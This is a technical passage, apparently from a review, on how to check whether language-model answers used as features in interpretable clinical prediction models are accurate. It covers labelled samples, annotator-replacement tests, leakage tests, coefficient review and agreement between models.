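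Combining the features would give a more stable number. For example, if the radiologist marked six features per report, the sample would have 300 positives, enough to estimate the overall sensitivity to within 3 or 4 points. The uncertainty would be somewhat larger than that because findings in the same report aren't independent. But common findings such as tubes and opacities would supply most of the 300, so the result would help a developer choose between two answering models but not help someone decide whether to trust the coefficient for Kerley B lines.

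### Choosing reports that are likely to be positive

A radiologist needs to label far fewer reports if the sample includes extra reports that are likely to be positive. The answering model's answers are a convenient way to find them, but the developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose there are 10,000 reports, and the model answers yes to the question about Kerley B lines for 300 of them. The radiologist labels 100 of these and 200 of the rest:

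| Model's answer | All reports | Labelled reports | True yes among those labelled | Estimated true yes in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 300 | 100 | 60 | 180 |
| No | 9,700 | 200 | 1 | 48.5 |

In the labelled sample, the model found 60 of 61 positives, which looks like a sensitivity of 98%. But each labelled report from the "yes" group stands for 3 reports, and each one from the "no" group stands for 48.5. The correction weights each report by $w_i = 1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the chance that the developer selected it:

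$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i\,a_i}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i} = \frac{60 \times 3}{60 \times 3 + 1 \times 48.5} = 79\%$$

Here $y_i$ is the radiologist's label and $a_i$ the model's answer, both written as 1 or 0.

The corrected figure is still very uncertain because it depends on a single missed case. If the radiologist had found no missed cases among the 200, the estimate would have been 100%, and if she or he had found two, it would have been 65%. The exact interval for one case in 200 implies a sensitivity from about 40% to 99%. Precision is easier to measure and needs no correction. Of the 100 reports with a yes, 60 were right, so precision is 60%, give or take 10 points.

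If the features are probabilities, the developer can choose a better sample by taking more reports with scores between, say, 0.1 and 0.5, where the model's answer was uncertain, and fewer with scores near 0. This works well if the missed cases tend to score in that range. But a report might describe Kerley B lines in words the model misses and score 0.02, so the sample also needs some reports from the lowest group. Searching for a phrase such as "Kerley" would find the reports that name the sign outright. Those are probably also the easiest for the model, so the measured sensitivity would be too high.

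### What recent accuracy figures cover

Labelling a new sample would be less necessary if current models were known to answer this kind of question correctly. Recent results are good, but mostly for facts that reports state explicitly. According to the review *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, Di Palma and colleagues compared five language models at turning free-text prostate MRI reports into structured data. Average accuracy was generally above 96%, and the best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, reached 98.6%. All five extracted prostate volume, prostate dimensions and PSA density (the level of a blood marker divided by prostate volume) without error. Differences in how physicians wrote their reports changed the scores by about 5% on average, so a sample from one physician might not represent a whole department.

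Another review, *From assistance to autonomy*, describes ClinNoteAgents, a system that reads the notes of heart failure patients. On 3,544 notes from 2,065 patients, its "conditional accuracy" was above 90% for several vital signs. The term probably means accuracy among the notes for which the system returned a value. If so, a blood pressure the system missed wouldn't count as an error.

Deciding whether a note shows signs of cognitive decline takes more judgement than copying a measurement. *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data* (2025) tested two workflows for refining prompts, which reached F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.91. The one that used AI agents had a specificity of 1.00, meaning essentially no false alarms. With so few false alarms, either F1 score implies a sensitivity of about 82% or 83%, so it missed roughly one case in six. Both workflows did worse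 on the validation data. The agentic one still had a specificity of 1.00 there, so its lower score must have come from missing more cases. Measuring how well a refined prompt works therefore requires labelled documents that weren't used to refine it.

Language models have clearly improved since Flan-T5, but these studies can't show by how much on the CHiLL questions, because they used other questions and other records. Prostate volume and blood pressure are also standard items with standard names, and none of the studies tested a rare sign or a feature that a specialist had only just thought of. It would be fairly easy to fill part of this gap by having a current model, run on a hospital's own computers, answer the 105 questions for the 50 reports that the CHiLL radiologist has already labelled. The evidence on rare features would still be weak, but the results could be compared directly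 with Flan-T5's.

### When models label concepts in place of people

Good results on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested this with images in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They compared concept labels from general image-and-text models with the existing labels of three public datasets, using the same list of concepts for every model.

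They tested three labelling models. CLIP scores how well a phrase matches an image, Grounding DINO locates objects that fit a description, and LLaVA answers questions about an image, much as an answering model does for text. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the concepts.

| Images | Concepts | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
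| Celebrity faces | 39 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| Computer-drawn shapes | 42 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

The best model for birds was mediocre on faces. All three models did badly on the computer-drawn shapes, even though the concepts were simple, such as color and shape. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models had learned these concepts but that their training data contained few such artificial pictures. Models could likewise do badly on easy questions about text if a hospital uses unusual templates or abbreviations.

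The study is limited evidence about expert questions because it used images instead of text, concepts such as bill shape and hair color, and a small version of LLaVA. The researchers expected larger models to label better but left them out because of the cost, and models have improved a lot since. The large differences between datasets are more relevant here than the scores.

The study also measured whether poor concept labels led to poor final predictions. On the shapes, the task was to say whether an image contained a particular object. A concept bottleneck model trained on the dataset's own concept labels scored 0.99 on both the task (measured by F1) and the concepts. One trained on CLIP's labels still had an F1 of 0.96, although its concept score was only 0.31, so someone who saw only the final predictions would have little reason to suspect the concepts. Debole and colleagues describe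 the concept score as an average AUROC. On the usual scale, 0.31 would be worse than guessing, so the gap between the two models is safer to interpret than the value itself.

### The labels that SNOW's developers already had

SNOW, the Stanford system in which agents choose the features, was unusually well suited to a direct check. *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon et al., 2025) describes how oncologists and data scientists spent a year extracting features by hand for all 147 patients. The clinician-guided method covered the same features and notes, so the team could compare each of the model's values with an expert's.

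Wang and colleagues report how well each set of features predicted recurrence, but not how often the values matched. The abstract of their later version also compares only predictions. Eleven recurrences are too few to distinguish the methods by AUROC, but the same patients would provide plenty of data on extraction. Every patient had a biopsy report covering 12 standard locations, so asking whether each location contained cancer would give 1,764 answers. On average, about 41% of a patient's sampled regions were positive, so roughly 720 of the answers would be yes. That is enough to estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within 2 or 3 points, or somewhat less precisely because locations in the same patient tend to be alike.

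Measuring agreement for each feature would also show where the model went wrong. In the first version, the clinician-guided features predicted recurrence less well than the manual ones. The difference could be due to chance, or the model might have misread one important item, such as the percentage of each tissue sample that was cancerous. The developers say this item is hard to extract because some reports give a percentage and others give only lengths, in either centimeters or millimeters.

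SNOW has its own checking step, but a language-model agent performs it. The developers' project page, *SNOW*, includes an example for this percentage at one location. The extraction agent first returned nothing for reports that gave only lengths. The validation agent detected this in a sample of notes and instructed the extraction agent to divide the length of the tumor by the length of the tissue sample. For a report with a 2 mm tumor in a 0.8 cm sample, the extraction agent then returned 250% instead of 25%. The validation agent instructed it to double-check its calculations and cap all percentages at 100. After a third attempt, the validation agent accepted the feature.

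The agent caught an error because a percentage above 100 is impossible, but a similar mistake can produce a believable number. If the tumor is 2 mm long and the sample 3 cm, the correct answer is about 7%, but ignoring the units gives 67%. The cap could also hide errors by turning 250% into 100%, which is allowed but still wrong. The four notes listed for the final check either gave a percentage or contained no cancer, so none of them tested the calculation. A comparison with the oncologists' values for all 147 patients could have caught such errors.

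### When a model may replace an annotator

Even a precise accuracy figure leaves open how accurate is accurate enough. People make mistakes too, as the clinicians' hand-made entries in the bowel disease study showed. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with the people it would replace. Their test requires several annotators to label the same documents, and it works as follows:

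1. Leave out one annotator. For each document, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as the person left out.
2. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of documents on which the model matched the others at least as well as that person did, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.
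3. Use a t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster.
4. Repeat this for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Calculate the *winning rate*, which is the share of annotators for whom the model succeeded in step 3. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose three radiologists and a model answer the question about an enlarged heart for 100 reports. With one radiologist left out, the model and that radiologist tie on 80 reports, the radiologist does better on 12 and the model on 8. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho^h$ is 0.92. Although the model did slightly worse, it clearly succeeds with an allowance of 0.2 (t = −3.6), but not with an allowance of 0.1 (t = −1.3). To pass overall, it has to succeed against two of the three radiologists.

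Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts' time costs more. This is a sensible way to save money, but it makes the test most lenient where experts are scarce. They accept other values if the researcher can justify them, for example by the consequences of errors, so a hospital might reasonably choose a smaller allowance.

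The recommended minimum is three annotators, since two provide no consensus to compare against. Between 50 and 100 documents are usually enough, and the t-test needs at least 30. With an allowance of 0.1, models that passed typically needed 100 to 150 documents. Asking three radiologists 105 questions about each of 100 reports would produce 31,500 answers, while measuring each rare feature's sensitivity precisely would require about 730,000.

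The researchers applied the test to six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on eight datasets with no labelled examples in the prompt, and on a ninth with four examples. In the dataset most like the expert questions, trained annotators answered yes/no questions about how news articles framed climate change. Five of the six models passed on it. The annotators agreed with each other only 79% of the time, and GPT-4o matched their majority answer 80% of the time, so a model that passes may be about as inconsistent as the annotators.

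Results also varied between questions about the same material. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed the check on questions about color but had difficulty with questions about shape. A developer would therefore have to test each of the 105 questions separately and correct for 315 comparisons.

The test can pass a model that misses every case of a rare finding. Suppose two of 100 reports describe Kerley B lines, all three radiologists find both, and the model answers no every time. Whichever radiologist is left out, the model ties on 98 reports and loses on two, so $\rho^f$ is 0.98 and $\rho^h$ is 1. The model passes against all three, even with an allowance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a set of summaries, 89% of which human raters had given the top score for consistency. The small model Mistral-v3 also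 gave mostly top scores and passed on consistency, even though its ratings on the dataset as a whole correlated poorly with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rarer answers, but in the Kerley B example that would make the result depend mainly on two reports.

Passing also doesn't show that the answers are correct, because the standard is the other annotators' opinion. Annotators who are careless or confused by the question are easier to beat. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed, and to use a small allowance and more documents if agreement was low.

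CHiLL had only one expert, so the standard test wouldn't have been possible. For this situation, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less qualified annotators and testing whether they or the model come closer to the expert's answers. McInerney and colleagues could have asked a few trainee radiologists to label the same 50 reports. The standard would still be what the question's author meant, which is what matters for a faithful feature. But the trainees would have to understand the questions. If they had never heard of a Shmoo sign, the model could beat them and still miss most of the reports that the radiologist had marked.

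## What indirect evidence can and cannot show

Developers with few or no expert labels can still check their features indirectly. They can look at how well the final model predicts, whether its coefficients make clinical sense, whether individual cases hold up on a close reading, and whether different answering models agree. These checks cost far less than labelling thousands of reports. Each can expose certain faults, but features that don't match their questions can still pass.

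### Accurate predictions and leakage

The linear model receives only the feature values from a report. Good predictions of edema don't prove that the answers are right, because wrong answers can also be related to edema.

Suppose 100 reports describe no Kerley B lines, so the right answer is no for all of them. Flan-T5's probability of "yes" averages 0.25 for the 50 patients with edema and 0.10 for the other 50. A column that should be constant now helps to separate the two groups. This is leakage. In symbols, let $c$ be the true answers to all the questions, $f$ the feature values and $y$ the target. There is no leakage if

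$$P(y \mid c, f) = P(y \mid c)$$

which means that someone who already knew the true answers would learn nothing more about the target from the features.

Hard answers can leak too, if the wrong yes answers fall mostly on patients with edema. One likely route in X-ray reports is the name of the target, which the reports often state outright. A language model that reads "edema" may give Kerley B lines a higher probability simply because the two usually go together. (HACHI's inflated first score on brain injury came from scan results in the notes, and probably not from wrong answers.)

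The best place to look for leakage in CHiLL is the task of predicting death in hospital, where McInerney and colleagues could compare Flan-T5's answers to ten questions with the ten corresponding billing codes.

| Features | AUROC for death in hospital, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Ten recorded codes | 0.697 ± 0.037 |
| Hard answers to the ten matching questions | 0.699 ± 0.035 |
| Probabilities for the same questions | 0.752 ± 0.032 |

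If the answers were just imperfect copies of the codes, they shouldn't predict death better than the codes do. The hard answers don't, but the probabilities outperform the codes by 0.055. That lead is more surprising because the codes cover the whole stay, while the notes cover only the first 48 hours.

Luck could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The two intervals overlap between 0.720 and 0.734, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. Even if the two scores came from separate groups of patients, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.025, which puts the lead at 2.2 standard errors. Testing both models on the same patients usually makes such a comparison more precise.

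Another explanation is that the codes are wrong and Flan-T5 is right. Hospital coders leave out diagnoses that appear in the notes, so a model that reads the notes could recover them. But that should also have helped the hard answers, which did no better than the codes. This explanation holds only if Flan-T5's own errors cancelled the gain in the hard answers but not in the probabilities.

Leakage fits the pattern more easily. The probability of heart failure that Flan-T5 assigns may partly reflect how sick the patient is overall, which matters for survival but isn't part of the question. Some clinicians might welcome the extra information, but they would be wrong to read the coefficient as the effect of having the diagnosis. The evidence for leakage isn't conclusive either, because probabilities also retain legitimate information that a yes-or-no answer discards, such as weak evidence of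 a diagnosis.

Labelling a few hundred patients could help separate these explanations. Clinicians would answer the ten questions from the notes, and the researchers would check whether the probabilities still predict death among patients with the same true answers. At the database's overall death rate, a sample of 300 patients would include about 35 deaths, enough to detect a large effect.

The tie between the hard answers and the codes on mortality is also weaker evidence than it looks. The hard answers scored lower than the codes on readmission (0.589 against 0.645) and on groups of diagnoses (0.651 against 0.798), so they had clearly lost some of the information in the codes. On mortality, either that information didn't matter or something else made up for its loss.

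### Shuffled labels and random words

Researchers working on concept bottleneck models have developed tests for leakage, several of which appeared in 2026. All the tests concern images, so their numerical results don't apply to clinical notes, but the ideas do.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a test in which the concept labels are shuffled at random among the training images and the model is then trained as usual. The labels no longer describe the images, so a model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing. On a dataset with 100 categories, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.01, a model with hard concept values scored 0.010. A "label-free" model, which uses continuous similarity scores from CLIP as its concept values, scored 0.653, about the same as with unshuffled labels. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones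 improved the hard model's accuracy from 0.620 to 0.751 but made the label-free model much worse.

A model can be nearly as accurate with random words as with real concepts. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested a method that assigns each concept to certain bird species and then looks for it only in pictures of those species. With random words as concept names, the model was almost as accurate as an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction, because a "concept" marked present only in pictures of one species is practically the name of that species. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked for every concept in every picture, but models built on random words still did much better than guessing. De Santis and colleagues conclude that the field still has no systematic way to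 tell whether a model has learned its concepts as intended.

A little algebra explains why meaningless features can work. Suppose two hidden numbers, $s$ and $t$, describe a patient, and the target depends only on $s$. Two features have impressive names, but their values are really the arbitrary mixtures $f_1 = s + 2t$ and $f_2 = 3s - t$. A linear model can still recover $s$ exactly:

$$\frac{1}{7} f_1 + \frac{2}{7} f_2 = \frac{(s + 2t) + (6s - 2t)}{7} = s$$

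Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that if $m$ numbers describe everything a network has extracted from an image, a classifier can normally reconstruct the network's original prediction from $m$ or more random mixtures of those numbers. In their experiments, accuracy rose with the number of these random mixtures, or "random concepts", and models with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random ones. CHiLL's 105 probabilities all come from one language model reading one report, so they could also contain much general information about the report, whatever the questions are about.

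Schmalwasser and colleagues also devised a check whose result a trained classifier can't distort. Their artificial pictures each show one object, and a fixed rule determines its category from concepts such as "red", "striped" and "square". They applied this rule to the predicted concepts instead of using a classifier trained on them.

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy of the trained classifier | Accuracy of the fixed rule |
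|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True labels, very different pictures | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Labels from an object detector | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With 36 categories, guessing would give about 0.03. The trained classifier had adjusted to concept values that no longer meant what their names suggested, and the fixed rule could not. Random errors did little harm because they averaged out while the model was learning to detect the concepts, but it learned consistent errors as part of the concept. Flan-T5's errors can't average out this way, because CHiLL doesn't train it. For clinical text, an established risk score can serve as the fixed rule, because its weights don't adapt to new inputs. HACHI's comparison using the Kheterpal index was a test of this kind, so it is better evidence about extraction than the AUROC of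 HACHI's own models.

Image models show a result similar to the mortality puzzle, in which predicted features beat the recorded ones. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues trained classifiers on people's own concept labels for bird photographs. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. Leakage is again only one possible explanation. One crowd worker labelled each picture, and a yes/no label leaves out shades and proportions that the photograph contains, so the researchers treat 37.5% as a rough reference, not a ceiling. They then restricted a network so that each concept score depended on a small patch of the picture. The accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the extra information had come from outside the patch.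 Even the restricted model often used the bird's head to score concepts about its wings and tail.

These tests must be adapted for expert questions, since CHiLL has no concept labels to shuffle. A developer could replace the radiologist's questions with 105 irrelevant ones, such as whether the report mentions a bicycle, and train the linear model on the resulting probabilities. Its AUROC would show how much accuracy is possible without any meaningful questions. The developer could also delete the sentence that describes a finding and ask the question again. If the probability hardly changes, it must depend mainly on other parts of the report. Neither test requires a labelled dataset, although someone has to find the right sentence to delete.

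### Errors that barely change the score

Leakage can make unfaithful features predict well. A separate problem is that ordinary errors in the features may barely worsen predictions, especially when there are many features. The best example is a brain study, *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024). Its method, QA-Emb, uses the same kind of features as CHiLL. Three people listened to stories in a brain scanner. GPT-4 wrote 674 yes/no questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", and smaller language models answered them for every stretch of ten words in the stories. A linear model then used the answers to predict the activity at each point in the brain.

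Asking 674 questions about every ten words takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a much smaller model to imitate all the answers in one step. On new stories, it matched the original model's answers 88.5% of the time, which means about 78 of the 674 answers differed for a typical stretch of text. Yet the average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111, or to 0.113 when the smaller model's probabilities were used instead of its yes/no answers. For one of the three listeners, the smaller model's yes/no answers did slightly better than the original ones.

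Benara and colleagues explain that each prediction combines many questions and many stretches of text, so single errors have little effect. This helps anyone who only wants predictions, but it makes the correlation a poor check on whether the answers are right, because more than a tenth of them could change with hardly any effect on it. The 88.5% is also an average over all questions, so the imitation could have answered no every time for some rare features without lowering it much.

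Many of the questions also contributed little. With only 29 of them, the correlation for one listener was 0.122, compared with about 0.136 for the full set. Since dropping the other 645 questions lowered the correlation so little, wrong answers to many of them could also go unnoticed. A hospital model with five questions, like HACHI's, depends more on each one, so errors should show up more clearly in its predictions.

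Benara and colleagues checked the language models' accuracy directly, but on other questions, using 54 datasets that each had a yes/no question and known answers. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to 50% for the question "Is the input about math research?" The texts whose correct answer was no came from fields such as chemistry and were full of numbers and notation, and the models answered yes for most of them. The question would probably have been easy if those texts had been about sports. Accuracy therefore depends on the documents as well as the question, especially on how closely the "no" cases resemble the "yes" cases. For example, asking whether a report describes a bat wing opacity is harder when most of the reports without one describe some other opacity.

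The researchers point out that their brain study involved simpler questions and much shorter texts. That is a fair reason to expect better accuracy there, but it doesn't confirm it. An average over 54 other questions can show that a model is generally competent, but not which of 674 new questions it gets wrong. A good average can also include a question on which the model does no better than chance.

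### Coefficients that make sense

In the brain study, the question about whether a sentence describes a physical setting had large coefficients in areas that neuroscientists already associate with places. This is encouraging, because random features would be unlikely to produce such a map. The question about physical actions produced a pattern, mostly on the right side of the brain, that has little basis in earlier research. Benara and colleagues suggest that such patterns could lead to new insights, but they could also come from wrong answers, and it isn't possible to tell which from the coefficients alone.

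McInerney and colleagues tested more formally how well their models agreed with an expert. Their radiologist had marked which features should support each target label. The researchers ranked all 105 features by coefficient and calculated the ranking's AUROC, the chance that a marked feature has a higher coefficient than an unmarked one. The table compares these results with how well the same models predicted their labels.

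| Target label | Questions listed under it | Agreement of the ranking with the radiologist | AUROC of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 1 | 1.00 | 0.764 |
| Pneumothorax | 4 | 0.84 | 0.911 |
| Edema | 14 | 0.62 | 0.910 |
| Support devices | 24 | 0.49 | 0.925 |
| Lung opacity | 2 | 0.29 | 0.899 |
| Average of all 12 labels | | 0.67 | 0.877 |

An average of 0.67 is better than the 0.5 that random coefficients would give, so the features' names carry some meaning. The agreement is modest, though. Only five of the 12 labels had their highest coefficient on a feature that the radiologist had marked.

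The most extreme scores are the least reliable. If the radiologist marked only the two features listed under lung opacity, the standard deviation would be about 0.21, so random coefficients would often give a score as low as 0.29. The perfect score for an enlarged cardiomediastinum depends on a single feature. The score for support devices is more informative because it uses about 24 marked features, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.07. That model's ranking agreed with the radiologist no better than chance, yet its predictions were the second best of the 12 models.

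Low agreement doesn't establish that the answers about devices were wrong. Some devices on the list are so rare that giving them weight would do little to reduce the model's error in training, and the questions about tubes overlap, so weight is split among them. Low agreement is still a reason to look more closely at the features.

High agreement can mislead as well, because a language model has learned many of the same associations as the radiologist. Suppose that none of 1,000 reports describes Kerley B lines and that 200 of the patients have edema. The answering model wrongly answers yes for 60 of the patients with edema and for 20 of the others. A logistic regression with this one feature would give it a coefficient of

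$$\ln\left(\frac{60/140}{20/780}\right) \approx 2.8$$

The coefficient for Kerley B lines is large and positive here, as a radiologist would expect, even though every "yes" answer is wrong. When an answering model makes errors that fit medical common sense, the resulting coefficients look sensible.

A coefficient can have an unexpected sign even when the feature was extracted correctly. An apical lucency is a dark area at the top of the lung that suggests a pneumothorax. A pneumothorax can make part of the lung collapse (atelectasis), so the feature should support the atelectasis label. In CHiLL, its coefficient was negative. McInerney and colleagues suspect a known habit called *satisfaction of search*, in which radiologists who have found something as urgent as a pneumothorax may not go on to look for atelectasis or mention it. If so, the coefficient correctly describes the reports, just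 as the negative weight on asthma correctly described the pneumonia patients. But nobody tested this explanation, and badly extracted answers could also have produced the negative sign. Reading a few dozen reports with high values for apical lucency would help decide between these explanations.

Consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, is a classic sign of pneumonia. In one case the researchers examined, Flan-T5 correctly gave this feature a high value, but the linear model had a negative coefficient for it when predicting pneumonia, perhaps because features such as "lobar opacity" describe much the same finding and took over its weight. So the fault was in the linear model, not in Flan-T5's answer, though the model still predicted pneumonia correctly because of other features.

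In the readmission model, by contrast, the likely problem was Flan-T5's answers. Coronary atherosclerosis had one of the largest coefficients, which made little clinical sense. The researchers could check this result only because the condition also had a recorded code. When they used the recorded codes instead of Flan-T5's answers, coronary atherosclerosis did not have one of the largest coefficients, so they suspect that Flan-T5 had answered this question badly.

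Hindsight makes such reviews less reliable. McInerney and colleagues found it intuitive that the question about a life-threatening condition had the lowest coefficient for readmission. Perhaps patients with such conditions often die and so can't return. But people could have explained the highest coefficient just as easily, since very sick patients often come back to hospital. A prediction about the sign is stronger evidence if the expert writes it down before seeing the result, as the radiologist did for the ranking.

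Agreement also stops being evidence once developers enforce it. HACHI requires every coefficient to have the expected sign, so the signs will look right whatever the features contain. Removing CHiLL's counter-intuitive features, which its developers suggest as future work, would have the same effect. It might make the model safer or more acceptable to clinicians, but the sensible signs would no longer be evidence for the features.

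### Reading single cases

A linear model makes it easy to investigate a surprising prediction. Before overruling the CheXpert labeller on edema, CHiLL's radiologist looked for the feature behind the model's apparent error. The two features that contributed most were "alveolar filling process" and "alveolar fluid", and both described the report accurately. The radiologist thought they could support edema, although they more often point to pneumonia or something else. The radiologist concluded that the label was wrong only after reading the full report.

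This kind of reading can find things that don't show up in summary scores. Here it found a labeling error that had counted against the model. But McInerney and colleagues chose this case because edema seemed plausible at first glance. The case shows what a review can achieve, but not how often the features are right.

Reviews that start from surprising predictions also tend to miss errors that cancel out or push the prediction in the right direction. The negative coefficient for consolidation was found only because someone examined a correct prediction. Missed findings are even harder to notice. CHiLL's display lists the features with the highest values, so it includes false alarms but not the findings that Flan-T5 missed, which have low values. To catch those, the radiologist would have to read the report without the list and write down what should be on it.

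Reading the report before looking at the features also helps because someone who has just seen "alveolar fluid: 0.95" will probably be more willing to accept a vague sentence as support for it. McInerney and colleagues warn that an explanation can make clinical sense even when the features behind it are false.

A handful of cases also gives an even rougher estimate of error rates than 50 labelled reports do. If a feature is correct in all of ten randomly chosen reports, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its error rate is still 26%.

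### Agreement between models

Without labels, a developer can ask several models the same question, or one model the same question in several wordings, and count how often the answers agree. If two models are each right for 90 of 100 reports, how often they agree depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

| The two models' errors | Both right | Both wrong | One right, one wrong | Agreement |
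|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same report | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Independent | 81 | 1 | 18 | 82% |
| Always on the same reports | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The models look most reliable in the last row, where they give the same wrong answer for ten reports. High agreement therefore can't show that the models are accurate, since two models that answered no to every question would agree perfectly.

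Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. If a yes/no question has one right answer and two models disagree about 30% of reports, one of them must be wrong each time. Their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one model is wrong on 15% or more of the reports. Disagreement is therefore an easy way to find bad questions and to choose reports for an expert to label.

Statisticians have long tried to estimate accuracy from agreement. In *latent-class estimation*, the true answer is a hidden ("latent") category, and a program looks for the prevalence and error rates that best explain the observed pattern of answers. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979, for several clinicians assessing the same patients. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how it could work with only two diagnostic tests, by using two populations with different prevalences. Two tests have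 four possible combinations of results, which give three independent proportions per population, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities.

In the simplest case, two models have the same accuracy $p$ for both true yes and true no reports. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability $a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Solving for $p$ gives

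$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

as long as the models do better than guessing. An agreement of 82% gives $p = 0.90$, which is correct for the independent errors in the table. For the shared errors, an agreement of 100% gives $p = 1$, so the method would declare two models perfect when both are wrong 10% of the time.

The standard methods assume *conditional independence*, which means that once the true answer is known, an error by one model doesn't make an error by the other more likely. This assumption is implausible for language models. If a patient's note describes their father's heart disease, that sentence can cause the same error in every model, however the question is worded.

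Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how far repeated answers from one model depart from independence. They asked seven open models, with three different prompts, whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. Each model judged each of 250 items ten times per prompt, which gave 52,500 judgements to compare with human labels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers about the same item, $N$ answers are worth

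$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the part of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten answers were worth only 1.07 to 1.81. With correlations this high, even a thousand answers would be worth no more than two.

The researchers fitted the standard latent-class model in 42 settings, one for each combination of model, prompt and part of the data. It underestimated the total error rate in all of them, and its 95% intervals for the rate of false yes answers never contained the value based on human labels. Zhang and Martinez propose a version that also estimates the correlation between repeated answers, which requires at least five answers per item. On the balanced data, its intervals for the prevalence and for the rate of false yes answers contained the right value 90% of the time. The method works poorly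 as the correlation approaches 1, where a model repeats the same answer every time, right or wrong, and when a model barely distinguishes true yes cases from true no cases. In the second case, some human labels improved the estimate of the prevalence but not the classification of single items.

Using different models instead of repeated answers may help, but developers can't assume that it removes the problem. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, point out that language models share training texts, benchmarks and methods, and that some learn from the output of others. They prove that if errors can depend on one another in any way, the answers alone reveal nothing about the prevalence. The proof is short. Let $p(u)$ be how often a pattern of answers $u$ occurs, for example "yes, yes, no" from three models. If $\theta$ is the prevalence, and $q_1$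 and $q_0$ are the frequencies of the pattern among true yes and true no reports, then

$$p(u) = (1-\theta)\,q_0(u) + \theta\,q_1(u)$$

Suppose the answers are unrelated to the truth, so that $q_0 = q_1 = p$. The equation then holds for every prevalence from 0 to 100%. The answers can't rule out this case, however many models there are and however well they agree. For the same reason, the answers can't reveal the models' sensitivity or specificity. Assuming that true yes reports get at least as many yes answers as the others doesn't help, because the two groups could still be equal.

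Unlabelled answers can support some comparisons under stronger assumptions. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this for language models that grade the work of other models. With two possible grades, a judge that does better than guessing and has the same error rates for every candidate will rank the candidates correctly, given enough data. The same reasoning applies to comparing a finding's prevalence between hospitals. A model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% would answer yes for 15% of reports at a hospital where the prevalence is 10%, and for 25% at one where it is 30%. Both percentages are wrong as estimates of prevalence, but they rank the hospitals correctly. The order could change if one hospital's radiologists write in a style that the model reads less accurately. The paper also proves that with three or more grades, the ranking can be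 impossible to recover even if the error rates are the same for every candidate, and that averaging over judges cannot solve this.

For an estimate of the prevalence itself, Chen and colleagues turn to outside information about accuracy. If a model's sensitivity is at least $a$ and its specificity at least $b$, and it answers yes for a share $w$ of reports, the prevalence must satisfy

$$\max\left(0, \frac{w + b - 1}{b}\right) \le \theta \le \min\left(1, \frac{w}{a}\right)$$

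If a model has a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 90%, and it answers yes for 30% of reports, the prevalence is between 22% and 38%. This calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the two minimums have to come from reports that an expert has labelled. A small sample may not be enough. If a model is right about all 50 reports in a sample with five positives, the lower limits are only about 48% for sensitivity and 92% for specificity. If the same model answers yes for 5% of all reports, the prevalence could be anywhere from 0 to about 10%, so all of those yes answers could be false alarms.

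## What is lost when features go unchecked

Word counts often predict better than expert questions do, so the main reason to build a model like CHiLL is that a clinician can read it. An argument with three premises puts that advantage in doubt:

1. A coefficient is informative about a clinical finding only if the feature is faithful.
2. Someone has to establish faithfulness feature by feature.
3. Without reference labels, nobody has established it.

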